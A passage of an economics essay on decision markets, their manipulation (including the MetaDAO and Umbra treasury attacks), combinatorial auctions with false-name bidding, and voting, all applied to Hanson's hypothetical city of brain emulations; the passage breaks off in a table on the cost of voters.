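The market and the council both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's other three picks gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's other three. Nearly all of that difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's picks included the two best performers and the worst one. The market ranked Rocket Pool first and the council ranked it second, but its deposits on the Superchain stayed at zero, apparently because people were unsure which deposits counted.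 With only three differing projects on each side and one outlier, this is very weak evidence that the market chose better, and somewhat stronger evidence that it did no worse.

The market's forecasts were poor. Its five winners were forecast to add a total of about 239 million dollars, but a reply to the findings put the actual gain at about 31 million. The organisers suggest that forecasters using play money had no reason to avoid inflated predictions, and that the projects had an incentive to push their own prices up. The prizes may have made the forecasts worse. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) bases 75 per cent of a forecaster's score on percentage profit, which favours someone who stakes a small allowance on a long shot.

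In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the council objected to the comparison, saying the experiment had made it act like a trader without any information on how the projects would use the money. Optimism's staff replied that the council had been free to run its normal application process. Either way, the council had less information in this test than a grants committee usually has.

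The contest has a more basic flaw as a test of futarchy. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow *if* it received a grant, but no second market estimated its growth without one. A project that was going to grow anyway would therefore win. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* looked for an effect of the grants by comparing projects on either side of the cutoff. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical prices, but only the fifth received a grant. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth.

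In July 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a test that used real money and included the missing market. Four lending projects competed for one grant of 100,000 dollars. Each had a "funded" and a "not funded" market, and the grant went to the project with the largest gap between the two. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than 70,000 dollars in five days and chose Morpho, whose average deposits later reached 207 million dollars, 11.8 per cent above expectations. That is a good forecast from a small group, but one result can't separate the grant's effect from other influences on Morpho's deposits. Geer also wants stronger guardrails against insider bias, a reasonable worry because a project's team can trade on figures that it helps to produce.

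### What it costs to bend a price

People have a reason to distort a market that controls money. Suppose a clan wants the city to buy its overpriced cooling equipment. It buys adoption shares, and the adoption price rises. Anyone who knows the price is too high can sell to the clan and expect a profit. Their sales pull the price down, so the clan has to keep buying, losing money each time.

In the earlier market-maker example, a buyer paid 2,231 dollars to move a price from 0.50 to 0.60. If 0.50 was the honest price, the shares are worth only about 2,027 dollars, so a clan making this purchase would expect to lose about 204 dollars. Traders who push the price back to 0.50 expect to gain the same amount. If this happens a hundred times, the clan loses about 20,000 dollars to them. If nobody opposes the clan, it loses the 204 dollars once and sells its equipment. Protection against manipulation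 therefore comes almost entirely from other traders with money and a reason to check the price, rather than from the market maker.

Refunds change who pays and when. Each of the clan's two ways of widening the gap between the prices is free in one of the outcomes:

| The clan's trade | If the city adopts | If the city rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Buys adoption shares for more than they are worth | Loses the excess | Gets a refund |
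| Sells rejection shares for less than they are worth | Gets a refund | Loses the discount |

A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup* wrote that a rich trader can sometimes manipulate without risk by attacking only the FAIL market, because those trades are cancelled when the proposal passes. There is still some risk, since the attack may fail, but a successful attack costs only the use of the money. The clan's opponents, by contrast, get paid for stopping the proposal only if they bought cheap rejection shares.

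MetaDAO has faced both kinds of attack. Early on, a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy 50,000 dollars' worth of META below the market price. In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder says Hawkins spent 250,000 dollars trying to move the markets, much of it on the PASS side. Other traders sold against him and the proposal failed. Hawkins lost less than he spent, because the failure would have cancelled whatever he had bought in the PASS market.

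The larger attack came on 31 July 2026, when somebody proposed that Umbra, a privacy project governed by MetaDAO's markets, send its entire treasury of 1.57 million dollars to the proposer's own wallet. According to Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No*, the attacker pushed up the price of PASS with a series of small purchases, then drove FAIL down to 26 cents with a single sale of 103,600 dollars. This made FAIL a bargain for anyone who expected the theft to fail. Later, somebody sold 86,000 dollars' worth of PASS, and 67 more trades in eight minutes put PASS back below FAIL. The attacker gave up soon afterwards, having used about 135,000 dollars, and PASS finished 17 per cent below FAIL.

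Blockworks Research contrasts this with an attack on BonkDAO the month before, where an attacker bought about 4.4 million dollars of tokens, met the 1 per cent quorum in an ordinary token vote and left with an estimated 20 million dollars. The comparison favours markets, which give people a financial reason to take part. But the attacker at Umbra made the defence more profitable than necessary by attacking the FAIL side. People at MetaDAO could also have stepped in, since, according to Blockworks, six people hold administrative keys and any three of them can remove or cancel a proposal.

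Umbra's attacker also chose an obviously bad proposal. An ordinary-looking contract at a bad price would be harder to stop, and *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* works through an example. A consultant asks for a million dollars for useless work. A fair price for the token would be 0.98 if the payment is made and 1.00 if it isn't, and the rules require PASS to trade at 1.02 for approval. The consultant offers to buy any amount at 1.02, overpaying by 4 cents a token. Opponents would have to sell him 25 million tokens before he lost more on them than the million he stands to gain. If they sell him only 10 million, he loses 400,000 dollars on the tokens and still comes out 600,000 ahead.

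Token holders may well sell too few tokens. Selling in the PASS market means giving up the token if the proposal passes, and a loyal holder may prefer keeping a stake in an organisation that has been robbed of a little to taking cash. Letting people sell tokens they don't own would bring in more opponents, but they would need capital and a willingness to take risks. If a proposal looks certain to lose, hardly anyone will bother to tie up money against it. A comment on *Votes as buy orders* concludes that in equilibrium such proposals must sometimes succeed.

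The consultant's proposal doesn't have to be bad. In another of the essay's examples, a contractor asks for 300,000 dollars to do valuable work that will cost him 180,000. He buys shares to hold up the market price and waits to see how much opponents sell. If they sell so little that skipping the work would lose him only 120,000 on his shares, he takes the money and skips it. If they sell enough to raise that loss to 300,000, he does the work and his shares turn out to be worth what he paid, so he never loses more than the 180,000 the work costs.

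A reply to the essay questions whether this matters in practice. If a 2 per cent theft succeeded once, holders would expect more thefts and mark the token down by 5 or 10 per cent, which would make the first theft much harder. The essay's author answers that the next proposal must clear the same passing margin, so one theft doesn't make another more likely. The reply seems right about open theft, which would frighten every holder if it succeeded, but it is less convincing about padded contracts, which every organisation signs from time to time without its owners rushing to sell.

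Averaging the price over days, as MetaDAO does, protects against last-minute manipulation but leaves the market open to early manipulation. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* points out that most people trade late, while the average gives the quiet early hours the same weight. Suppose an attacker holds PASS 10 per cent above FAIL for the first four days of a five-day market, and defenders then hold it 10 per cent below on the last day. PASS still averages 6 per cent above FAIL, so the proposal clears the old 5 per cent margin. Quiet hours would be easy to find in an emulation city, because a fast clan could do weeks of planning in an hour while slower residents were still reading the proposal.

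### Manipulation in experiments

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, studied price manipulation in a laboratory. Participants traded an asset that could be worth one of three amounts, and they held private clues about which amounts to rule out. In some sessions the experimenters also paid some traders for a high price. Those traders bid more, but the final prices were no less accurate, because the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade.

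*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea 2009) models a market with informed traders, a market maker who sets the price based on total orders, and a manipulator who wants the price near a private target. The others know what the target is on average, so they subtract the expected push, and it has no effect on the price. They can't predict how far the actual target differs from the average, and this adds noise that hides informed traders' orders. The informed traders' profits rise, which makes it worth spending more to become informed. As a result, the price can be more accurate than it would have been without a manipulator.

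The model works if informed people have enough money to exploit the noise. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter 2013), manipulators had more money than in the earlier experiment, and they could wreck the market's ability to gather information and mislead people who relied on its prices. The results probably differ because of how much money each side had, rather than because of researchers' loyalties, since Porter worked on both experiments.

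Outside the laboratory, the effects of manipulation have sometimes lasted. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi examined trading on the betting site Intrade in the last two weeks before the American presidential election of 2012. One trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost millions of dollars. Outsiders can't be sure whether he was manipulating the price or stubbornly believed Romney would win. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) pushed prices at random in 817 markets on Manifold. The effects had faded after 60 days but were still visible. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of estimates recovered better. Manifold uses play money, and prices might have recovered faster with real stakes. But most proposals before a city council would be obscure questions with few traders and no outside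 forecast.

### When the traders are clans

No one has tested a market among copies, so the claims about clans here are inferences from these results and Hanson's description of emulation society.

If his thousand dominant clans were equally rich, a clan attacking alone would have a thousandth of their money, and the 999 others could profit by opposing it. The defenders would be in a much better position than in the experiment with well-funded manipulators, though less so against a coalition. Most of the opposing money would also have to come from clan treasuries, whose managers are politicians as well as investors. A clan might let a neighbour's overpriced contract through in return for the same favour next month. It would give up little money by doing so, because under the refund rule it would have earned little from stopping the contract.

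Anonymous trading would make such bargains harder to enforce, because a clan could promise restraint in public and buy underpriced rejection shares through an unknown member. Anonymity does less harm in a market than in an election, as long as traders bet real money, because a billion members betting a dollar each have no more influence than one member betting a billion dollars. If the city gave every citizen an equal stake, as Optimism did with most of its forecasters, a clan could gain influence by making copies. Optimism filtered out about nine in ten sign-ups as suspected bots, but an emulation city couldn't filter out copies this way, because each one is a person. A city that limits how much each trader may bet would need to know who is trading, and the gatekeeper essay gives a reason to want such limits.

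A clan with members in every utility and ministry would have inside knowledge that no single company has today, and its honest bets would make prices more accurate. But other traders are reluctant to bet against someone who might know more than they do. In the essay's example, a proposer keeps the terms of a deal confidential, and a sceptic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the deal is bad. If he sells a million tokens, he gains 26,000 dollars if the deal is bad and loses 60,000 if it is good. His expected loss is 8,400 dollars, so he stays out even though he thinks the deal is probably bad. A well-informed clan could put its rivals in this position whenever it liked, even by bluffing, as long as it was right often enough for people to fear its bets.

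The hardest case is a clan that can cause the outcome it bets on. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo, 2009) analyses this problem. Suppose a forecaster's job gives her some control over whether a project succeeds, and the city pays her $1-(1-r)^2$ if it succeeds and $1-r^2$ if it fails, where $r$ is the chance of success she reported. Under this standard scoring rule, she does best by reporting her honest belief. But if she has reported 0.2, she gets 0.36 if the project succeeds and 0.96 if it fails, so she has a reason to sabotage it.

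The city can remove the temptation by paying her a bonus of 1 if the project succeeds. Success then pays her 1.36, and no report would leave her better off with failure. The bonus doesn't distort her forecast, because it doesn't depend on what she reports. But every forecaster who could cause a failure needs her own bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any mechanism that never rewards sabotage has a cost to its sponsor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

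That would be ruinously expensive with a trillion emulations, but clans might reduce the cost. If a clan pools its members' winnings, one bonus paid to the clan could replace a billion individual ones, and the city would need only about a thousand bonuses. The saving depends on knowing how much the clan stands to gain from failure. A clan that placed its bets under unknown names, or in another city's markets, could collect its bonus and still profit from breaking the cooling main.

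It could also make money without betting at all. In the gatekeeper essay's last example, a supplier asks for a grant of 500,000 dollars in return for services worth 100,000. A fair price for the token would be 0.99 if the grant passes. The supplier then threatens to withdraw from the organisation if the grant is rejected, which lowers the FAIL price from 1.00 to 0.965. The PASS price must exceed the FAIL price by 2 per cent, so it now needs to reach only 0.984, and the grant goes through. Trading against the supplier would not help, because the prices correctly reflect what each decision would cause, not just what it correlates with. Rejecting the grant really would do more damage than paying it.

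A clan that supplied most of a city's cooling engineers could make this threat about almost anything. A city could only stop such threats by refusing the demands as a rule, even when paying would cost less in a particular case, and a decision market that adopts whichever option has the higher price can't do that. Reviewers would have to keep threats, vague contracts and disguised theft off the list of proposals. The gatekeeper essay concedes that its reviewers could use the same power to admit their own bad proposals and block everyone else's. In an emulation city the reviewers would all belong to clans, and control of their seats might be worth more than anything traded in the markets.

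## Combinatorial auctions for space, power and cooling

A city can use a decision market to judge whether another cooling main would pay for itself. Deciding who gets the space beside the main is a different problem, because a few hundred tenants could fill it in more ways than anyone could open markets for. For this, Hanson proposes combinatorial auctions, in which bidders bid on packages and the auctioneer picks the compatible set of bids worth the most. He worked on these auctions as a graduate student from 1993 to 1995, under the economists John Ledyard and David Porter, and years later wrote three blog posts applying them to an office, a human city and an emulation city.

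### Why an emulation city is hard to zone

Most human cities control building by zoning, in which a board divides the map into districts and sets rules for each. In *City By Combo Auction*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complains that these boards often serve their own districts at the city's expense. They keep out poor people with minimum plot sizes and height limits, leaving the city with nowhere to house workers it needs. He says most of the infrastructure that makes the big American cities great dates from the era of political machines, when one dominant party could coordinate building across a whole city. Americans dismantled the machines in revulsion at their unchecked power, and Hanson wants to restore the coordination without that power.

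Zoning works tolerably well for houses because most of what a house needs doesn't depend on the neighbours. In the centre of an emulation city, nearly everything a block of computing hardware needs depends on what surrounds it. The block is worth a lot if coolant reaches it and almost nothing if it doesn't. Its value also falls if the neighbours run hot or shake it, if they block the removal of failed parts, or if signals take too long to reach the emulations its occupants meet all day. A planner can't say what one volume is worth without knowing what will fill the volumes around it, and the value of those volumes depends in turn on what fills the first.

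Big computing centres avoid the problem because one owner plans them, mostly with uniform parts in regular structures. Hanson doubts that this would work for a large city of diverse organisations. One developer could own the whole site and negotiate with every tenant, but would then have much the same power as the old political machines.

### What a bid would say

Hanson's simplest example, in *Office By Combo Auction* on Overcoming Bias, comes from NASA's Ames research centre, where his group once moved into a new building. People claimed offices by putting their names on a map, and senior people could bump junior ones. Hanson instead imagines an auction in which each worker has a budget and bids on combinations of features, such as a closed room near two named colleagues and far from the lunch room. A computer then searches for the assignment with the highest total of bids.

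Overcoming Bias gives a much longer list for an emulation city. A bid could specify the volume, shape and orientation of the space, the power and cooling it needs, and the most the bidder will pay for them. It could also specify the position and size of the openings for swapping parts, the longest acceptable distance to particular other residents, the weight the structure must carry and the strain it must survive in an earthquake. For some items, such as vibration, the bidder would state both the most it will tolerate and the most it promises to cause. A bid could also limit the chance that an explosion destroys both the site and the distant backups of the minds in it. Each commitment would have a duration and a penalty for breaking it.

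Utility companies would bid as well. A cooling firm might offer to remove a set amount of heat from specified places in exchange for a particular strip of space for its pipes and a minimum price. The auction would then choose tenants and pipes together. Hanson suggests that the revenue could pay the fixed costs of the utilities and repay the city's investors.

This scheme handles shared facilities badly. Suppose a main costs 50 to lay and is worth 20 to each of five neighbours. Each would rather the others paid. If each offers only 5, the auction leaves out a main worth twice its cost. Hanson expects this underbidding and suggests adjusting for it, but any known adjustment would give the neighbours a reason to understate their values further.

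Some readers doubted that anyone could list the bid terms so far ahead. One asked in a comment on Overcoming Bias who in 1900 would have expected uranium-235 to be an important material in the next century. The same reader suggested that data pipes using different formats might be as hard to substitute for one another as coal and propane. The auction can handle such surprises if the city can add bid terms as it learns what tenants care about. Whoever decides when to add a term would also decide whose needs the auction can take into account.

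### Finding the best set of bids

Let bid $j$ offer the price $v_j$ for a set of items $S_j$, and let $x_j$ be 1 if the city accepts the bid and 0 if it doesn't. The city has to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j v_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j:\, i \in S_j} x_j \le 1 \text{ for every item } i, \qquad x_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

The constraint prevents the city from selling the same item twice. A supplier's offer is a bid with a negative price. Other constraints keep the demand for cooling within the capacity of the suppliers whose offers the city accepts.

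Suppose the city is selling two neighbouring volumes, X and Y. Clan A offers 100 for both together and has no use for just one. Clan B offers 60 for X, and clan C offers 70 for Y. The city accepts B and C, whose bids total 130. But if B and C need a shared pipe that a supplier will lay for 40, and A doesn't, then their bids bring in only 90 after the cost of the pipe, and A should win.

With three bids, anyone can check every possible set, but each further bid doubles the number of sets, and a hundred bids make about $10^{30}$ of them. Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, note that this winner determination problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large instance. They add that modern software for integer programming (optimisation with whole-number choices) routinely solves it. The worst cases are artificial,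 and real bids tend to have structure the software can exploit.

A reader of *City By Combo Auction* proposed avoiding the difficulty by having people bid a price per unit, which would make the optimisation much easier. That fails when bidders need packages. Suppose A still offers 100 for X and Y together, and a rival who wants only one of them offers 60 for either. A should win, but no unit prices produce that result. Keeping the rival out requires a price of at least 60 for each volume, and A would then have to pay 120 for a pair worth 100 to it.

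Hanson's own remedies reduce the work without changing the problem. The auction could run in rounds, publishing a tentative layout after each, so that bidders add detail only where it might matter. Software could infer a tenant's preferences from its ratings of other sites. The city could also have competing calculators do the search while keeping the bids secret. This suits the problem because good layouts are hard to find but easy to check. The city adds up each layout's accepted bids, tests them for conflicts and takes the best layout submitted by the deadline, whether or not a better one exists. The deadline would have to be short, since an eight-hour search would keep the typical emulation waiting for eleven months of its own time.

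### Changing a city that already exists

Because real cities are never empty, Hanson has tenants bid for one period at a time, with an option to keep a similar use of the space in later periods at the same price. Tenants also specify in their bids the compensation the city owes if it revokes the option.

Suppose a tenant pays 50 a month for a volume, with an option for the next month and compensation of 30 if displaced. A newcomer who offers 70 doesn't displace the tenant, because the city would keep only 40 after paying the compensation, less than the tenant's 50. A newcomer who offers 120 does, because the city would keep 90. Agreeing on the compensation in advance also prevents holdouts. If a builder needs ten adjoining volumes, the last tenant can't demand more than the agreed amount to leave.

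Hanson suggests using futures markets on later winning bids to estimate what each option costs the city when it is granted. If the futures price of the volume for next month is 90, the city could expect to get 90 without the option. With it, the city can either keep the tenant at 50 or evict it and keep 60 after compensation, so the option costs 30, and the tenant's bid must beat rival bids without options by at least that much. In an economy that doubles every month, rents in the best locations could rise quickly, which would make a long option at a fixed price very expensive for the city. If the city accepted a bid that let the tenant name any compensation it liked, the tenant would in effect own the space forever.

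### What the winners pay

Winners could simply pay their bids, but then everyone would have a reason to bid less than a site is worth to them, and the software would be optimising false numbers. The classic answer is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or Vickrey pricing for short, named after the economists who developed it. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. If $w_{-i}$ is the highest total the city could reach without bidder $i$, and $S_j^*$ is what bidder $j$ actually wins, the price is

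$$p_i = w_{-i} - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(S_j^*).$$

Without B, the city's best option would be A's bid of 100. With B, the only other winner is C, who bid 70, so B pays the difference, 30. Without C, the best total would again be 100, and B bid 60, so C pays 40. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays, so every bidder does best by stating its true value.

The city collects 70 in total, though A offered 100 for the same space, so A could fairly complain. These prices lie outside what economists call the *core*, the set of prices at which no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal. According to Prasad and colleagues, some winners in an American spectrum auction paid nothing for certain packages under this rule, even though losers had bid competitively for them.

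Vickrey prices are also much harder to compute than the allocation, because the software must solve the allocation problem again with each winner left out, and the errors add up. Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, point out that if each solution may be off by some amount, total payments may be off by twice that amount for every winner. Suppose a city auctions space worth 10 billion to 100,000 winners, using software that always comes within 0.01 per cent of the best total value. Each solution could be off by 1 million, and total payments by up to 200 billion, twenty times the value of everything sold. The prices could therefore be meaningless even though the allocation was nearly optimal.

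### One clan under two names

Suppose B and C are not interested, and A faces a clan that values the pair at only 80. If the clan bids honestly, it loses. Instead it bids 100 for X under one member's name and 100 for Y under another's, and the two bids win with a total of 200. Without the first name's bid, the other bids could total 100. With it, the other winning bids still total 100, because the second name counts as a separate bidder. The first name therefore pays nothing, and neither does the second. The city collects nothing, and both volumes go to a clan that values them less than A does.

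The clan would have won in the same way if the pair had been worth 1 to it. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) reports that bidding under false names can make a Vickrey auction's allocation arbitrarily worse than the best one, even when no bidder values items more together than apart.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) proved in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* that no combinatorial auction, whatever its price formula, can always choose the most valuable allocation and also make it best for every bidder to bid honestly under one name.

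Suppose an auction always gives space to the bidders who value it most, and honesty is always the best policy. One bidder values volume X at 7 and wants nothing else, another values volume Y at 7 and wants nothing else, and a third offers 12 for both. The first two should win. Because honesty is the best policy, the price charged to the bidder for X can't rise with its bid as long as it keeps winning. It would still win if it valued X at just over 5, so the auction can't charge it more than about 5. The same limit applies to the bidder for Y. If a single bidder who values each volume at 7 takes their place, it could pose as both of them, so the auction can't charge it more than about 10 for the pair. Finally, suppose this bidder values each volume at only 5.5. The rival's 12 should beat its 11. But if it claims to value each at 7, it wins the pair for at most about 10 and gains at least about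 1, which contradicts the assumption that honesty is the best policy.

Yokoo and colleagues also found conditions under which bidders gain nothing by using false names. One is that the items are substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never reduces demand for another. Identical server racks might qualify, but space and cooling don't, because anyone who finds cooling too expensive will want less space for hot machines. The rule is safe when the city could have sold the items separately, but it fails when the city needs package bids.

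The attack is still risky, because if another bidder had offered 90 for X alone, the clan's first name would have paid 90, more than the pair was worth to the clan. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that when two bidders compete for two identical items, honest bidding is an equilibrium if each has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution of values. The risk protects the auction only when bidders don't know what the others will bid, and Hanson expects the leading clans to know one another very well. If a clan can predict that nobody else wants X or Y separately, the risk disappears.

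### What the remedies cost

An obvious remedy is to make every bidder prove who it is. This can work in human auctions because setting up a convincing second company is expensive. In an emulation city, a clan's second bidder is a real citizen, so the auctioneer would have to know which original each bidder came from. If clans are as well known as Hanson expects, this is feasible, and the auction could treat all bids from one clan as coming from one bidder. But two firms whose managers belong to the same clan could then no longer compete honestly for a site, and a clan could still pay a member of another clan to bid on its behalf.

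A fee for each name would discourage false names without any investigation. Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, calculates how high the fee must be in one market design without money transfers. In his model, honest reporting becomes nearly optimal in a large market only if every participant's share of the names shrinks towards zero. City growth alone wouldn't achieve this, because clans that grow with the city keep the same share. The fee would have to apply to bidders rather than to all citizens, since an emulation with only a tenth of its income to spare could hardly afford it.

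The city could instead choose a rule that bidders can't exploit with false names, and accept a worse allocation. The simplest such rule is to sell everything as one bundle. A would then get X and Y, and the city would forgo the extra 30 that they were worth to B and C. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes a more refined protocol that did better than a single bundle in simulations, though it doesn't guarantee the best allocation. According to Gafni and colleagues, under reasonable conditions a false-name-proof auction of $m$ items can't guarantee more than a fraction $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible value. That is two-thirds for two items but 2 per cent for 99. Actual results would usually be better than this worst case, but the guarantee is little use to a city with millions of volumes to let.

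Charging winners what they bid also makes the trick unprofitable, since the clan would pay 200 for a pair worth 80. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) makes the same point about selling a single item, where an extra bid below the bidder's true value can't beat the bidder's own honest bid, and one at or above that value brings no profit if it wins. The drawback is that everyone bids less than their true value and has to guess by how much.

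Core pricing is the most promising compromise. The auctioneer starts from the Vickrey prices and raises them until no group of bidders would have paid more in total for a different allocation. B and C must together pay at least A's 100. The version that most auctioneers use picks the prices closest to Vickrey's, so B pays 45 and C pays 55. In the two-name attack, the two names must together pay at least 100, so the clan loses 20 or more. Every group of winners must pay for the loss it causes as a group. A clan's names are such a group whether or not the city knows that they belong together, so nobody has to investigate identities.

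Regulators have used this version in more than ten spectrum auctions, which raised over 20 billion dollars according to *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022). The paper also notes that no core-selecting rule makes truthful bidding the best strategy in general. If B had bid 50 instead of 60, it would have paid 40 instead of 45. C has the same incentive to bid low. But if B bids 45 and C bids 50, their total falls below 100, and A wins although the volumes are worth 30 more to B and C. Abhishek and Hajek (2012), in *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, show that this incentive can grow with the number of winners. Whichever core rule the auctioneer uses, there are markets with two winners in which one of them pays at least 50 cents more for every extra dollar it bids, and markets with a thousand winners in which one pays at least 99.9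 cents more, almost the full dollar it would pay if winners paid their bids.

Prasad and colleagues show that the conflict sometimes disappears if the city knows something about the bidders in advance. Suppose the city is certain that X is worth at least 45 to B and that Y is worth at least 55 to C. It can then charge them those amounts, which together equal A's bid, and honest bidding is still their best strategy. Copying might help the city learn these minimums, because what a site earned for one member of a clan is good evidence of what a similar site would earn for another. But if the city overestimated a minimum, it would turn away a tenant who should have won.

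### Bidders who cooperate

Identity checks don't stop different people from colluding. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two items at 10 and 9, another values them at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. Under Vickrey pricing, each gets its favourite and pays 8. If each pretends to want only its favourite, they get the same items and pay nothing. Core pricing doesn't prevent this either, because it uses the reported bids, and no losing bids remain to push up the price.

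Two clans can also carry out the two-name attack together. If X is worth 40 to one and Y is worth 40 to the other, A's bid of 100 should beat them. But if each bids 100 for its volume, both win and pay nothing under Vickrey pricing. Neither can gain by dropping out, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. Core pricing does prevent this attack, because the two clans would have to pay 100 between them for space worth 80.

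Suppliers may be the worse problem. Klemperer (2002) describes how bidders in some auctions of many identical units can enforce a cartel without a written agreement. Each bids a very high price for slightly less than its agreed share. If everyone keeps to the shares, nobody has to pay those prices, but if one bidder takes more, they all pay them. The British electricity regulator believed that generating companies had colluded implicitly in this way when selling to distributors. An emulation city might have only a few large power and cooling firms, and they would meet in the same auctions month after month.

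Secret bids make a cartel harder to police, because its members can't see who cheated. After the American broadcast auction described below, the regulator kept the names of losing bidders confidential for two years, according to Next TV's *FCC Reveals Losing Bids, Bidders in TV Incentive Auction*. Two years might be longer than the whole era of emulations. It would also be hard to keep bids secret from clans that supply the city's clerks and programmers, and clan members who trust one another hardly need to check on each other anyway.

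### Auctions on a large scale

The closest thing yet to re-planning a crowded space by auction took place in 2016 and 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) explains that private trades would probably have failed, because wireless companies needed large contiguous blocks and any station in the middle of one could have demanded an exorbitant price. Congress removed this power to hold out by guaranteeing each station interference-free coverage on some channel, but not necessarily its old one.

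On the buying side, the FCC offered each station a price that fell round by round. Before each reduction, software checked whether the station could fit into the remaining channels alongside the stations that had declined to sell. If it could, the station got the lower offer and could accept it or leave the auction with a guaranteed channel. If it couldn't, the FCC bought the station out at the last price the station had accepted.

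This repacking problem covered 2,990 American and Canadian stations and 2,575,466 interference constraints, and it too is NP-complete. Off-the-shelf software solved too few cases, so the researchers built a checker that runs eight algorithms in parallel. It solved more than 95 per cent of the problems in the few minutes available. When it couldn't solve one, the FCC treated the station as if it didn't fit, which could make the auction more expensive but never left a station without a channel.

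The FCC's broadcast incentive auction raised 19.8 billion dollars. The FCC paid 10.05 billion of it to 175 stations and sent about 7 billion to the Treasury. The largest payment to a single station was 304 million dollars, according to Cablefax. Another 957 stations that sold nothing had to change channels, as did 30 that had agreed to move to a lower band, according to TV Technology's *987 Stations Displaced, 175 Broadcasters to Split $10 Billion*. The stations had 39 months to move, according to TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* (2017).

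Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues tried to compute the ideal outcome for comparison. They couldn't finish the calculation for all 1,399 eligible stations in several days, but they could for 218 stations around New York. With the specialised checker, a simple version of the falling-price auction lost only about 5 per cent more broadcasting value than the ideal. Using a crude checker instead raised the cost by 73 per cent and lost 42 per cent more value. The FCC's formula for setting different prices for different stations cut payments by about 31 per cent but lost some value. These are simulations with invented station values, but they suggest that a city could get close to the best layout without computing it, and that poor search software would be very expensive.

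London's transport authority puts several hundred bus routes out to tender and lets companies bid for combinations, which makes sense because one depot can store and maintain the buses of several routes. But a discount for a package doesn't prove that running the routes together costs less. Suppose an operator could run either of two routes for 80, with no saving from running both. It asks 100 for each, or 195 for the pair. A rival that could run the first route for 70 asks 98 for it, and nobody else bids less than 103 for the second. The authority takes the pair at 195, because the best alternative costs 198. It saves 3, but the routes cost 10 more to run than if the rival ran the first. In the same way, a clan that dominates the power supply could use a discounted package of power and cooling to drive out a better cooling firm.

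Auctions for packages of space are rarer. In Amsterdam, the housing corporation Stadgenoot auctioned floor space in a new building it called a *solid*, and over a hundred bidders took part. *Solids* (2012) describes how Stadgenoot delivered the units as bare shells, each with access to a shaft for ventilation, drainage and electricity, and let the tenants decide how to use them. *Combinatorial auction design for real-estate markets* (2012) explains that the designers chose the pricing and feedback rules after laboratory experiments and wrote municipal and building regulations into the optimisation. Lubin and Parkes's *Allocating and Pricing Data Center Resources with Power-Aware Combinatorial Auctions* proposes a similar market for computing resources and electricity inside a data centre, which is as close as existing technology comes to Hanson's city.

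### From one building to a city

The FCC knew every station and every interference constraint before its auction started. An emulation city would learn many of its constraints from the bids, and some bidders would misstate how much vibration or heat they produce. Someone would have to measure both in every volume and collect the penalties, or the city couldn't rely on the promises in the bids.

The FCC also had thirteen months, which the typical emulation would experience as more than a thousand years. In that time, an economy that doubled every month would grow about 8,000-fold. A city would therefore have to auction small parts of itself almost continuously, while holding most of the layout fixed. Each auction would be easy to compute, but the city could miss improvements that need many tenants to move at once. To make such moves possible, it could copy the American guarantee of some channel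 rather than a particular one, and promise each tenant equivalent hardware, cooling and signal delay without promising a location. Moving would be easier for emulations than for television stations, since a mind can travel as data and leave its old hardware for the next tenant.

Losing its space would be more serious for an emulation than going off the air in 2017 was for a station, which was paid to close. The emulation would lose the hardware it runs on and, unless its clan found it a place elsewhere, would have to run more slowly, go into storage or end. One reader compared Hanson's proposal to the novel *Accelerando*, in which humans lose the inner solar system more by being outbid than by being exiled. A city could reserve some cheap hardware on its outskirts, where any citizen could run slowly at a fixed price. It would have to decide how much to reserve and whether every new copy has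 a right to a share. An auction can't settle either question, because the richest bidders would set the terms for the poorest.

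## Votes, copies and coalitions of clans

An auction can't decide how much cheap hardware a city should reserve for its poorest citizens, and a decision market can't choose its own outcome measure. Human cities settle such questions by voting, usually with one vote for each adult. Hanson says that one vote for each emulation would work badly, mainly because voters would be very cheap to make.

### The price of a voter

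Because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, a clan that can afford one typical worker can afford a great many slow copies instead:

| Speed of each copy | Copies for the cost of one typical worker | How long polling day feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human | 1 | 2.7 years |
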